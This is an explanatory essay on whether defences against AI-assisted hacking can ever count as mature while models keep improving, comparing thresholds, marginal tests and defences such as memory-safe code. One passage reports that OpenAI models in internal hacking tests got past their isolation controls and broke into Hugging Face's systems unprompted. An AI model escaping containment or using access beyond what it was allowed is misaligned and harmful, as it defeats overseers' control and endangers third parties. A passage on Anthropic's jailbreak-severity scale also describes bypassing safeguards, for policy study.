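# Can defences ever be called mature while AI capabilities keep advancing?

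## The plan to restrict AI until defences mature

Some AI models can now do things that would help an attacker, such as finding weaknesses in the software that runs hospitals and power grids. One strategy is for the developer or a government to first limit who can use such a model, which gives defenders time to strengthen whatever it could help someone attack. Once the defences are good enough, everyone gets access.

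The order of access matters because these abilities are dual-use, meaning that the same skill can serve harmful and beneficial ends. A model that can find a flaw in banking software is useful both to the bank that wants to fix it and to a thief who wants to exploit it. Restricting the model permanently would deprive the bank as well as the thief. Releasing it to everyone on the first day would mean that the thief might exploit the flaw before the bank could fix it.

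The strategy mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, because new abilities tend to appear in them first. It also depends on someone being able to withhold the model. Nobody can withhold an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers cannot recall such a model after release. Users can also get around its built-in safeguards.

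The best-known instance of this strategy is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic gave a model with unusual hacking skill to selected organisations that build or maintain important software, and withheld it from the public. It wrote in the announcement that defending the world's software might take years, and that AI capabilities would probably advance substantially within months. If both are true, defenders may finish preparing for one model long after attackers have moved on to a better one. It is then unclear what it would mean for defences to be mature, that is, good enough that access to AI should no longer need to be restricted.

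### A flaw, an exploit and a patch

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker could take advantage of. An exploit is the code that does this. A patch is the developer's fix, and it protects only machines where it has been installed. If attackers exploit a flaw before a patch is available, the flaw is a zero-day. The patch gap is the time a published patch takes to reach users, and attackers can still exploit the flaw during that time.

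On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Thieves had already stolen exploits for it from the US National Security Agency, as Microsoft recounted in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, the WannaCry ransomware, which locked computers and demanded payment, hit more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries.

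English hospitals were among the victims. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the patch. The attack still disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, locked staff at 34 of them out of their devices, and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Every infected organisation was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows.

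A plan that waits until defences are ready is hard to carry out if officials can't tell whether they are ready or get them fixed. Before the 2017 WannaCry attack, NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts and none had passed, but it could not order any of them to fix anything. The Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether trusts had followed its advice, so although a patch existed, nobody in charge could have said how many hospitals had installed it.

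Restricting an AI model is meant to cover the same interval. A model that can write exploits is like the agency's tools before they were stolen, and the restriction should keep that ability from spreading until the hospitals have patched their systems.

### Why a dangerous ability gets cheaper

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that dangerous abilities become cheaper over time, which would make such a restriction harder to keep up. She writes that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls steeply once somebody has reached it.

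Policy can therefore have a frontier target or a fixed-capability target. A frontier target is whichever systems are the most advanced at the time. A government tracking progress towards human-level AI has a frontier target, and it can watch a handful of companies with enormous computing clusters. A fixed-capability target is any system that can do a specific thing, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. More people could own such a system each year, so a government with this target has to watch more and more of them. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land comes under scrutiny for the traces in the soil. With AI, she writes, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

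*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives early figures for this trend. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By a later count, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. These models are old, and the count measures training computation rather than dangerous abilities. But the leading open-weight systems still trail closed systems by only four to seven months, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

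Toner does not conclude that limits on access are pointless. She proposes to treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited window in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Preparation might mean building the newest models into defensive software before their equivalents spread, or stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic. (She offers these as a sketch, and says that she is not an expert in either field.)

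Better forecasting or holding back open releases would lengthen the buffer. Suppose tests in January clearly foreshadow an ability, a frontier model has it in April, and freely available models have it in October. Defenders who act on the forecast get nine months, while those who wait for the frontier model get six. Toner supports both ways of lengthening the buffer, including the existing practice of keeping the newest models private for a while. She thought one ability, helping novices create known pathogens, had already been forecast, and that work on defences should therefore begin at once.

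She is pessimistic, however, about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new misuse threats arrive within a few years, on top of economic and geopolitical turmoil. Even a single threat could arrive before defences are ready. Overhauling the security of critical infrastructure might prove extremely hard, or somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer retroactively. Software may be a case where the buffer is too short, since Anthropic guesses that the defensive work will take years and the lag is four to seven months. That lag is the time between release dates, though, which *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes from the time an attacker needs to get a substitute and from its actual use in an attack.

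### Nonproliferation without an end date

Toner was answering a position that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They want to keep AI that could cause a catastrophe away from terrorists and small rogue states, much as governments have tried to keep fissile material away from them.

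Their rule depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. If a dual-use technology favours defence, they would let it spread widely. If it favours offence and the possible harm is catastrophic, they would limit its spread. They consider it debatable whether to limit technology that favours offence but does only local harm.

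Hendrycks and colleagues class biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure as threats where attackers have the advantage. Developing a cure takes far longer than releasing a pathogen. Infrastructure operators may leave software unpatched for years or decades, because some systems cannot stop running and some depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. An attacker needs only one flaw that everyone else overlooked. They acknowledge that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, holds up better.

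To stop the spread, Hendrycks and colleagues would have governments track advanced AI chips, companies guard the parameters of their models against theft, and developers build in safeguards and check who their customers are. They also suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. In Toner's terms that is a fixed-capability target, and the disagreement is over whether anyone can keep a given capability restricted for long. Hendrycks and colleagues base much of their case for chip controls on a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computation that goes into a model and its performance on standard tests. This is a good reason to think that chip controls affect who can build the best model, but a weaker reason to think that they keep last year's performance out of reach, since the computation needed to match it keeps falling.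 Toner thinks that export controls could plausibly limit the number of giant clusters but are useless against someone with eight graphics processors in a basement.

Hendrycks and colleagues set no end date for these controls and no explicit condition for lifting them. They write that a standoff over AI should not last for decades, but this refers to deterrence between great powers, a separate part of their strategy. Their rule does imply that wide access would become right in a field if defence became dominant there, but they give little reason to expect that to happen. Their historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American attempt in the Cold War to build a shield against nuclear missiles, which cost a great deal and left offence dominant.

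### Adaptation and resilience

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish capability-modifying interventions, which change what AI capabilities exist or who has them, from adaptation, which reduces the resulting harm without changing either. Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can adapt by making staff contact details harder to find, training staff to recognise the emails, or planting false documents on its servers so that a thief who gets in cannot trust what he steals.

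They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a *given* spread of a *given* capability. A society that has adapted to one level of AI has therefore not shown that it can cope with the next. They use "resilience" for the ability to keep adapting, which means repeatedly identifying a risk, choosing a response, putting it in place and checking whether it worked. They do not expect this to be quick. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood.

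Their position on restrictions is somewhere between Toner's and Hendrycks's. Rules that apply above a fixed level of capability would cover more and more small developers, and perhaps one day private citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. Rules that apply to whichever developers are ahead at the time may stay workable. They recommend that companies release frontier systems in stages to give society more time. They also worry that readers will take their argument as permission to drop restrictions, which they still regard as crucial.

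Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, are more hostile to restriction. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, they call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, limits people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification they think it needs.

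Limiting which models companies may release scores badly on this test, and Kapoor and Narayanan think it would also work badly. It relies on a single chokepoint. Open-weight models trail the frontier by months, so a government serious about this approach would have to restrict them too, and then ordinary paid access to capable models. The restrictions would have to grow as AI improved. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could make them all ineffective, and the damage would be worse if society had not prepared in the meantime.

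Their evidence for resilience is the history of computer security. Companies and researchers responded to the worms of the early internet with better operating systems, rewards for reporting flaws, automated testing and faster patching, without restricting access to computers. Automated testing tools that anyone could download have long found flaws at a scale no person could match, and defenders still came out ahead. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison from inside Anthropic, but more cautiously. They also expect defenders to gain more in the long run, but think attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers are careless about release.

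Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help for a short time, and they acknowledge that the earlier transition was painful. They also raise the hardest objection to their own alternative, resilience, which is that it needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. The US federal government has so far done little of this. If the lag is a few months, a slow government will act too late, whether or not resilience is the better idea.

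### How the plan could fail

Suppose a developer holds back a model and promises to open access when defences meet some condition. Two outcomes would count as failure.

One possible outcome of the plan is permanent restriction, because access never opens if defences never meet the condition. Defenders might simply stop improving. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises a similar worry, that the effort to keep models from bad actors will draw money and political attention away from upgrading defences. Defenders might also improve steadily and still fall short, if the condition rises with offensive potential (the harm an attacker could do with the AI available to them) and each new generation of models increases that potential. The drawbacks of restriction would continue in the meantime. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) lists several,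 including delays to useful innovations and the difficulty outsiders have in verifying a developer's claims about a model they cannot use.

The other failure is premature relaxation, in which access opens before defences have met the condition. A developer can do this deliberately by releasing the model. It can also happen without the developer's choosing it, if a thief steals the weights or a rival publishes an open-weight model with the same ability. Ee and Kraprayoon compare premature relaxation with the end of China's "zero Covid" policy. Lockdowns had given the country roughly two years to prepare, but its vaccines were weaker than Western ones and few of the elderly had taken them, and a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended.

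A restriction can delay defenders longer than it delays attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes the time sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute for a withheld model from the time defenders need to obtain one and use it legally. On this account, anyone who claims that a restriction gives defenders time should name the groups it affects and state what protection defenders can deploy, and when. If attackers find a substitute first, they could use it against a hospital that is still waiting for permission to use an equivalent model.

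## Ways to define mature defences

Definitions of maturity are easier to compare on a concrete case, so imagine a network of hospitals that runs software written by other companies. When one of those companies publishes a patch, the hospitals need some days to test it and install it on all their machines. Attackers start work on the same day, because a patch shows them where the flaw was. (Anthropic gives this as a reason for blocking its model Claude Fable 5 from writing exploits automatically.)

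Suppose that a stronger model appears every six months and halves the time an attacker needs to write the exploit. Suppose also that free models, which anyone can download, catch up with the best model after six months. The hospitals get faster too, but not as quickly. With invented numbers, the first eighteen months might go like this:

| Month | Time to write an exploit with the best model | Time to write an exploit with a free model | Time the hospitals take to patch |
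|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 days | 48 days | 30 days |
| 6 | 12 days | 24 days | 20 days |
| 12 | 6 days | 12 days | 14 days |
| 18 | 3 days | 6 days | 10 days |

The hospitals are safe from any attacker who needs more time than they do. In month 6 they are safe from attackers with a free model, who need 24 days while the hospitals need 20. They would not be safe if somebody stole or released the best model, because attackers using it would need only 12 days.

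### A fixed patching time

Officials could set an absolute threshold, one that doesn't depend on what attackers can do. For example, they might call the hospitals ready once patches are installed within 14 days. This looks cautious in month 0, because even the best model takes 24 days to produce an exploit.

In month 12 the hospitals can patch within 14 days, and officials lift the restriction. By then, an attacker with a free model needs only 12 days. Officials have declared the hospitals ready in the month they fell behind, after treating them as unready for a year in which they were ahead of attackers using free models. Six months later the hospitals patch in ten days, well inside the limit, but attackers need only six.

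A stricter limit of two days would last longer, but free models would pass it too within about a year. Patching time can also become the wrong measure as models get stronger. If a model can find and exploit zero-days, which have no patch yet, a hospital could install every patch within an hour and still lose its records.

This is a general problem with writing cyber thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, calls it inherently difficult to say when hacking ability becomes an extreme risk. New flaws keep appearing as old ones are fixed, and an ability that is advanced today may later be ordinary defensive practice.

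Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) defend fixed thresholds in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They cite the example of nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit on risk equal to the risks people accept in everyday life, about one death a year per 10,000 people. Engineers still use such limits. Under one common scheme, the strictest class of protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and Myers West want elected bodies to set similar limits for AI in defence and other critical systems. They object to AI companies setting their own limits, and to companies loosening them because a competitor or China might get ahead.

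Their subject is AI systems that fail in use, not hospitals that have to keep out hackers, but the argument still applies if the fixed number measures harm rather than patching time. Officials could say that attacks should cancel no more than one hospital appointment in 10,000 each year. That limit would not go out of date, because patients would care about it as much in month 18 as in month 0.

Checking a fixed limit on harm would be much harder, though. Engineers can test a safety valve thousands of times and expect next year's steam to behave like this year's, but nobody can test a hospital against next year's attackers. Officials would have to estimate what those attackers could do and update the estimate whenever a stronger model appeared. The goal can be a fixed limit, but officials would still need to compare hospitals' defences with attackers' abilities to know whether the hospitals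 had met it.

### Enough for a named level of capability

Officials could instead specify what the hospitals must withstand, such as the best model of month 0. That model needs 24 days to produce an exploit, and by month 6 the hospitals patch in 20 days, so they meet the condition. The developer can then release the model, but free models have just matched it.

By then there is a better model that needs 12 days. The hospitals cannot withstand it until month 18, a year after it appeared and six months after free models caught up with it. If officials repeat the exercise for every model, the result is a rolling restriction, in which each model is eventually released but the newest are always private. In this example the waits get longer, from six months for one model to twelve for the next. Bernardi and colleagues' definition of adaptation has the same limit because it covers a given capability.

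Existing scales could supply the named level. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, grades hacking ability from that of a technical person with no security background, through apprentices and experts, to that of a well-resourced state. AI companies have their own scales. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. These levels determine which safeguards OpenAI must put on a model. They don't measure society's defences, but somebody could use them to write a condition such as "hospitals can withstand attackers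 who have a High model".

Such a condition would not have lasted long. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that its upcoming model Astra was Critical. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model, in *Path to Astra*.

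OpenAI had trouble keeping its own safety rules up to date. The 2025 version did not yet specify what safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI planned to halt development of such a model until it had specified them, and it expected to update the document before any model got that far. Eleven days after the first announcement about Astra, it was still rewriting the rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. If a company can fall behind a level that it defined itself and could test for every week, a hospital network working towards the same level would probably do worse.

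Some levels may also have no matching defence yet. The 2025 framework lists few available societal safeguards for Critical biological capability, which includes helping an expert develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones.

### Keeping up with the best model

The strictest condition is that the hospitals can withstand the best model in existence, including models that developers keep private. The hospitals in the example never meet it. Over eighteen months they cut their patching time to a third, but the best model cuts the attackers' time to an eighth.

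AI progress has been uneven, which makes it harder for a defence to keep matching the newest model. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, published by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports of flaws discovered by AI came in single or double digits through most of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found more than 500 in open-source software. Anthropic then reported that Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious ones. The counts depend partly on how hard people looked, and defenders can fix flaws once they know about them. But a defence that has to match the newest model would have needed to adapt to both jumps within months.

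Letting the hospitals use the best model themselves would help, but they would still be slower than attackers using the same model. Even if a model writes a perfect patch in an afternoon, somebody has to check that the patch does not stop the machines that monitor patients, so the time to patch them safely probably can't fall close to zero, although the time to write an exploit can.

This condition is also stricter than it needs to be while the best models are private, since attackers don't have them. If a developer withheld every model until the hospitals could withstand the newest one, it would also withhold models that attackers could already match for free, which are the ones the hospitals could most safely use. The restriction would never end unless AI progress slowed or defences made a sudden leap.

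Private models are still some cause for worry. Thieves might steal one, and a private model can also do harm without being stolen. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal hacking tests in which OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. Hospitals that can resist only publicly available tools would have no protection against an accident like that.

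### Keeping up with what attackers can get

A less demanding definition counts the hospitals as mature when they patch faster than an attacker with a free model can work. They meet it in months 0 and 6 but not in month 12, so under this definition they can lose maturity even while patching faster than ever.

How long the hospitals stay mature depends on the proliferation lag, the time before a frontier ability appears in free models. If the lag were twelve months instead of six, an attacker with a free model would need 24 days in month 12 and 12 days in month 18, while the hospitals would need 14 and 10. The hospitals would stay mature throughout without doing anything differently. They have no control over this lag, and the developers who hold back their models control it only partly.

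OpenAI uses a similar idea, the "defender's window", to describe a short period in which defenders have access to strong models before attackers do. It does not expect the window to last. In an April 2026 cybersecurity plan, it judged that frontier hacking ability was unlikely to stay within a few American companies for long.

A developer using this definition to decide on a release has to count its own model among the tools that attackers would have afterwards. In month 6 the hospitals are safe against free models, but if the developer published its best model, attackers would have it the same day. They would need 12 days to write an exploit and the hospitals would need 20 to patch, which leaves eight days for an attack. Once the developer counts its own model, it is asking whether the hospitals can withstand that particular model, so the definition again depends on a named level of capability.

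The comparison with free tools is better for judging how safe the hospitals are now. It also needs to specify the attacker. Criminal gangs may depend on free models, but a foreign intelligence service could build its own or steal one, so the same hospitals' defences could be mature against the gangs but not against the intelligence service.

### Whether a release adds anything

Under the marginal test, the developer considers only how much its release would add to what attackers can already do, and ignores the state of the hospitals. Suppose the developer of the best model in month 6 is still holding it back in month 12. Free models now write exploits in the same 12 days, so a release adds nothing and the developer may go ahead. The hospitals still need 14 days, so they are behind the attackers with or without the release. The answer would be the same if they had never improved and still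 needed 30 days.

This is a good reason to stop restricting that model, because keeping it private deprives the hospitals of a tool without hindering attackers. But the result is not evidence that defences are mature.

Developers have written versions of this test into their safety rules. Under its 2025 text, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area if another company releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and may then make the change only if it judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, publicly admits the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

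The conditions are stricter than a plain marginal test, but they concern OpenAI's safeguards and the other company's. None concerns hospitals, power companies or anyone else who would face the attack. When OpenAI's advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. The framework does not require a public admission in that case.

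Anthropic and Google DeepMind have had similar provisions. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures, on the reasoning that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended some protections for the whole industry, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them. Google DeepMind's own adoption could depend on what others did.

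Small steps are a further problem. Suppose attackers need 12 days, and eleven companies in turn each release a model that shortens this by one day. Each company can fairly argue that its model made little difference compared with the one before, but attackers now need only one day, and no single release was responsible for the whole reduction.

A developer can prevent this drift by fixing the date of comparison. OpenAI does so for biology, where a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Better free models do not change that baseline. For hacking, though, the High level refers to "existing bottlenecks" without a date. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for legal purposes, the lowest hacking tier includes help equivalent to publicly available resources. Those resources improve every year, so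 models could become much more dangerous while staying in that tier. However, a developer that fixes the date could end up keeping safeguards on abilities that everybody has had for years.

### A severity score that can fall to zero

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, is a detailed example of a moving baseline. Anthropic proposes to rate each jailbreak from 0 to 4, with each step several times more serious than the last, by adding up scores for four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort a real attack would still take, and how easily an attacker could learn it. If the jailbreak gives no gain over existing tools, scoring stops and the rating is zero.

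Its main example is Log4Shell, a flaw found in 2021 in Log4j, software that a huge number of programs use to keep logs. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, the rating would have been serious. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the rating is zero, because the flaw is famous and every security scanner detects it. The ratings differ only because the baseline has changed.

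Anthropic applies the same reasoning to what Fable 5 may do. It tries to block the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks it is better to let Fable find it too, so somebody can fix it.

This makes sense for rating jailbreaks, since the purpose is to measure what the jailbreak adds, but it would be a poor guide to how safe the hospitals are. A hospital that never installed the fix for Log4Shell is as vulnerable to it as in 2021, and probably more so now that attackers can scan for it with free tools. The score is zero because attacks got easier for everyone, even though the hospital is no safer.

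### Nitze's criterion

The conditions so far all compare positions at one moment, whereas a Cold War rule compares what happens next. On 20 February 1985, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, gave a speech in Philadelphia about how the United States might shift from relying on nuclear missiles to relying on defences against them. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech records that he foresaw about ten years of deep cuts in offensive weapons, then a transition in which defences would contribute more and more. Like the plan to restrict AI, this transition needed some way of telling when the defences were good enough.

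Nitze required missile defences to work, to survive an attack on themselves, and to be "cost effective at the margin". *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) quotes his explanation of the last criterion, that adding defence must be cheap enough that the other side has no incentive to add missiles to overcome it. Otherwise the defence could encourage the enemy to build more missiles.

Despite the shared word, Nitze's criterion differs from the marginal test, which compares the world with and without one release. Nitze compared the cost of the next unit of attack with the cost of the next unit of defence. Suppose an attacker pays $5,000 for each new exploit and the hospital network pays $40,000 to test and install each emergency patch. The hospitals fail the criterion even in months when they are ahead, because each further round costs them eight times as much as it costs the attacker. If automatic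 updates cut their cost to $2,000 per patch, they would pass.

This makes Nitze's criterion more useful than a simple comparison of speeds when stronger models are on the way. A defender who pays less in each round can keep responding. But costs change, and if the next model writes the exploit for $500, the hospitals fail the criterion again. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner*, a 1980s paper in favour of missile defence, made the same point in the defence's favour, arguing that costs change as technology and doctrine change. Officials would have to repeat the calculation with each generation of models.

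Costlow, an analyst who worked on missile defence policy at the Pentagon, thinks that failing the criterion should not be enough to rule out a defence. The criterion assumes that the enemy knows the true costs, wants to spend more to get through, can afford to, and does not already believe it can get through. He also thinks hardly anyone applies it to other weapons. The aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford cost about $13 billion, and a weapon that could sink it would surely cost far less, but the United States still built it. If a system can stop ten warheads heading for American cities, he argues, nobody sensible would complain that the interceptors cost more than the warheads.

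He is also partly right about the hospitals. Spending $40,000 on a patch is worthwhile if it prevents thousands of cancelled appointments, whatever the attacker paid. But Nitze's criterion was a condition for building the defence, whereas a maturity condition in the plan for AI determines when to lift a restriction. The hospitals would keep patching either way, so failing the criterion could be a good reason to delay a release without being a reason to give up on defence.

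### One mature hospital and a mature society

So far, "mature" has described the defences of everyone attackers might target. Proposals for differential access, or giving selected defenders stronger hacking tools than the public gets, use the word for a single organisation. An organisation is mature if it has good security, follows the relevant rules, and has the staff and systems to use AI well. Developers would also consider how critical the organisation is, meaning how much harm would follow if attackers disabled it.

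Defences can be mature in one sense but not the other. A company that makes an operating system may be ready to use a model that writes exploits, because it can keep the model secure and repair flaws for a billion users. The model may still be unsafe to release, because hospitals that run the operating system may take weeks to install the repairs.

The standard for an individual organisation also tends to rise as models improve, because recipients need to be more secure when a model could give attackers more help. Proposals typically allow wide access to weak models, require identity checks and graded access for stronger ones, and limit the most dangerous to a short list of approved users. A hospital network that qualified for last year's model might not qualify for this year's, because the newer model would be more useful to a thief.

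The hospitals in the example are critical, but they would probably struggle to qualify for the tools that could help them, because healthcare organisations often lack the money and staff for basic security. Developers could give the model to the hospitals' suppliers, such as the company that monitors their networks, so that the hospitals benefit without handling the model. Developers could then widen access as more organisations become secure. This could begin well before society as a whole met any of the conditions above, and officials would not have to decide that a whole country is ready.

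### Code without the flaw

The fixed patching time failed because attackers got faster. A capability-independent defence, which does not weaken as attackers become more skilled, might avoid this problem. The best candidates in software remove the flaw instead of relying on defenders to repair it quickly.

Many serious security flaws come from programs that read or write memory they should not touch. The Windows flaw behind WannaCry was of this type. Memory-safe programming languages, such as Rust, rule out most of these errors before the program runs. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76 per cent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24 per cent, after it began writing most new code in such languages.

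A condition such as "all software that accepts connections from outside the hospital is memory-safe" could therefore be absolute without becoming outdated in the same way. If a flaw is absent, an attacker who can write an exploit in three days has no advantage over one who needs 24 days. Strong models could also help hospitals' suppliers meet the condition, and Anthropic lists translating code into more secure languages as a use that its safeguards for Fable 5 should not interfere with.

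But the condition covers only one type of flaw. Log4j is written in Java, a memory-safe language. Log4Shell worked without any memory error, because Log4j could be made to fetch and run code from an attacker's computer when it recorded a specially written message. A hospital running only memory-safe software would also have no extra protection against an attacker who steals a nurse's password.

In formal verification, programmers write down exactly what a program should do and then produce a mathematical proof, which a computer checks, that the code does it. In 2009 an Australian team completed such a proof for seL4, a small operating system core that keeps other programs isolated from each other. Even a more capable attacker can't find a mistake that the proof rules out.

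An attacker can look for something the proof left out. The original seL4 proof assumed, among other things, that the hardware worked correctly and that the translation into machine code introduced no errors. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that extract secrets by exploiting how processors guess their next instruction. A proof of the code's behaviour offers no protection against these attacks, because the leak is in the processor. The specification can also be wrong. If it allows any doctor's account to read every patient's record, a verified program will let a thief with one doctor's password read them all.

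With these defences, an absolute threshold can still work within limits that somebody has to write down. The claim that a program has no memory errors can stay true through several generations of models, but it isn't enough on its own to show that the hospitals are secure.

### Encryption and its mathematical assumptions

Encryption looks like an even better candidate. A thief who copies encrypted patient records can't read them without the key, however good a hacker he is. Without it, he would have to solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

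That last condition is an assumption about mathematics. Large quantum computers could break much of the older encryption, so the US standards agency, NIST, published replacements in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, are secure only if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Nobody has proved that they are, but cryptographers trust them because experts have tried for years to solve them without finding a fast method.

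Experts have been wrong about problems of this kind. In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE, an encryption method based on a different mathematical problem, among its candidates for further study. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke the smallest version of SIKE within about an hour on a single core of an ordinary, non-quantum computer. Cryptographers had studied the underlying idea for about a decade without finding the weakness.

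SIKE never became a standard, but its failure shows how suddenly a method that looks safe can fail. That failure is not evidence against lattice-based methods, which depend on different mathematics and which experts have studied for longer.

The strength of encryption doesn't depend on how well an attacker can hack, since better exploits won't solve a lattice problem. It may depend on how good AI becomes at mathematics, and the evidence that lattice problems are hard came mostly from human mathematicians. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also use lattices with extra structure, which designers add for speed but which an attacker might be able to exploit.

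This affects hospital records that have to stay secret for decades. A thief could copy them now and decrypt them when a better method appears, and no later patch would protect the stolen copies. If officials only checked that hospitals encrypt their records, a hospital using SIKE would have passed even the day after the attack on SIKE was published. A sensible condition would name the encryption standard, require systems that can switch to another one quickly, and require someone to review the choice whenever mathematicians or AI models find a better attack.

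## Models of a race between attack and defence

The numbers in the hospital example were invented, and with other numbers the hospitals could have stayed ahead. Researchers have built small mathematical models to find out what decides the outcome, mostly by borrowing from military theory and economics.

### When both sides search harder

If a developer gives everybody the same improved tool for finding software flaws, attackers will find more to exploit and defenders will find more to fix. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) worked out which side gains.

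In their model a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender fixes everything it finds, so the attacker's zero-days are the flaws that only the attacker found. As long as A and D are no larger than N, the expected number is

zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

Here are the results for a program with ten flaws when both sides are equally good at searching:

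| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

If an attacker and a defender each find one of a system's ten flaws at random, and both then improve to finding five, the attacker's expected number of zero-days (flaws the defender has missed) nearly triples. Beyond five, it falls as both sides improve. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. At low effort the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can exploit those the defender has missed. At high effort the defender finds nearly all the flaws, which leaves few to exploit.

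They give the same explanation for invasions. A wall along half a border is much less than half as useful as a wall along all of it, because attackers can go round it. Before the Second World War, France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but did not extend it along the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. Germany's plan relied on that gap.

This affects when to lift a restriction on an AI model. If only defenders get the better tool, the number of zero-days falls from any starting point in the table. If everyone gets it, the number rises until defenders can find about half the flaws, and then falls. Opening access could therefore do harm with one generation of models and good with a later one. Officials would have to know which half of the table applied, but nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains.

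The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime, and that each extra hour of searching finds as many flaws as the last. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed the first and third assumptions and found that the pattern still held. Correlation helps the defender, who fixes any flaw that both sides find. That could well matter with AI, because attackers and defenders who use similar models may find similar flaws.

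They are more cautious about new flaws. If defenders could find a large majority of the flaws in their systems, faster than programmers added new ones, this would "decisively favor defense". The model also has only one round, in which both sides spend everything at once.

A more serious problem for hospitals is that, in the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. WannaCry exploited a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to organisations that lag behind in security. Customers of large technology companies automatically benefit from some of those companies' spending on defence, but they often also run software of their own, which they have to defend themselves. A company such as Google could be at the bottom of the table, where defence wins, while a hospital that uses its products is still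 near the top.

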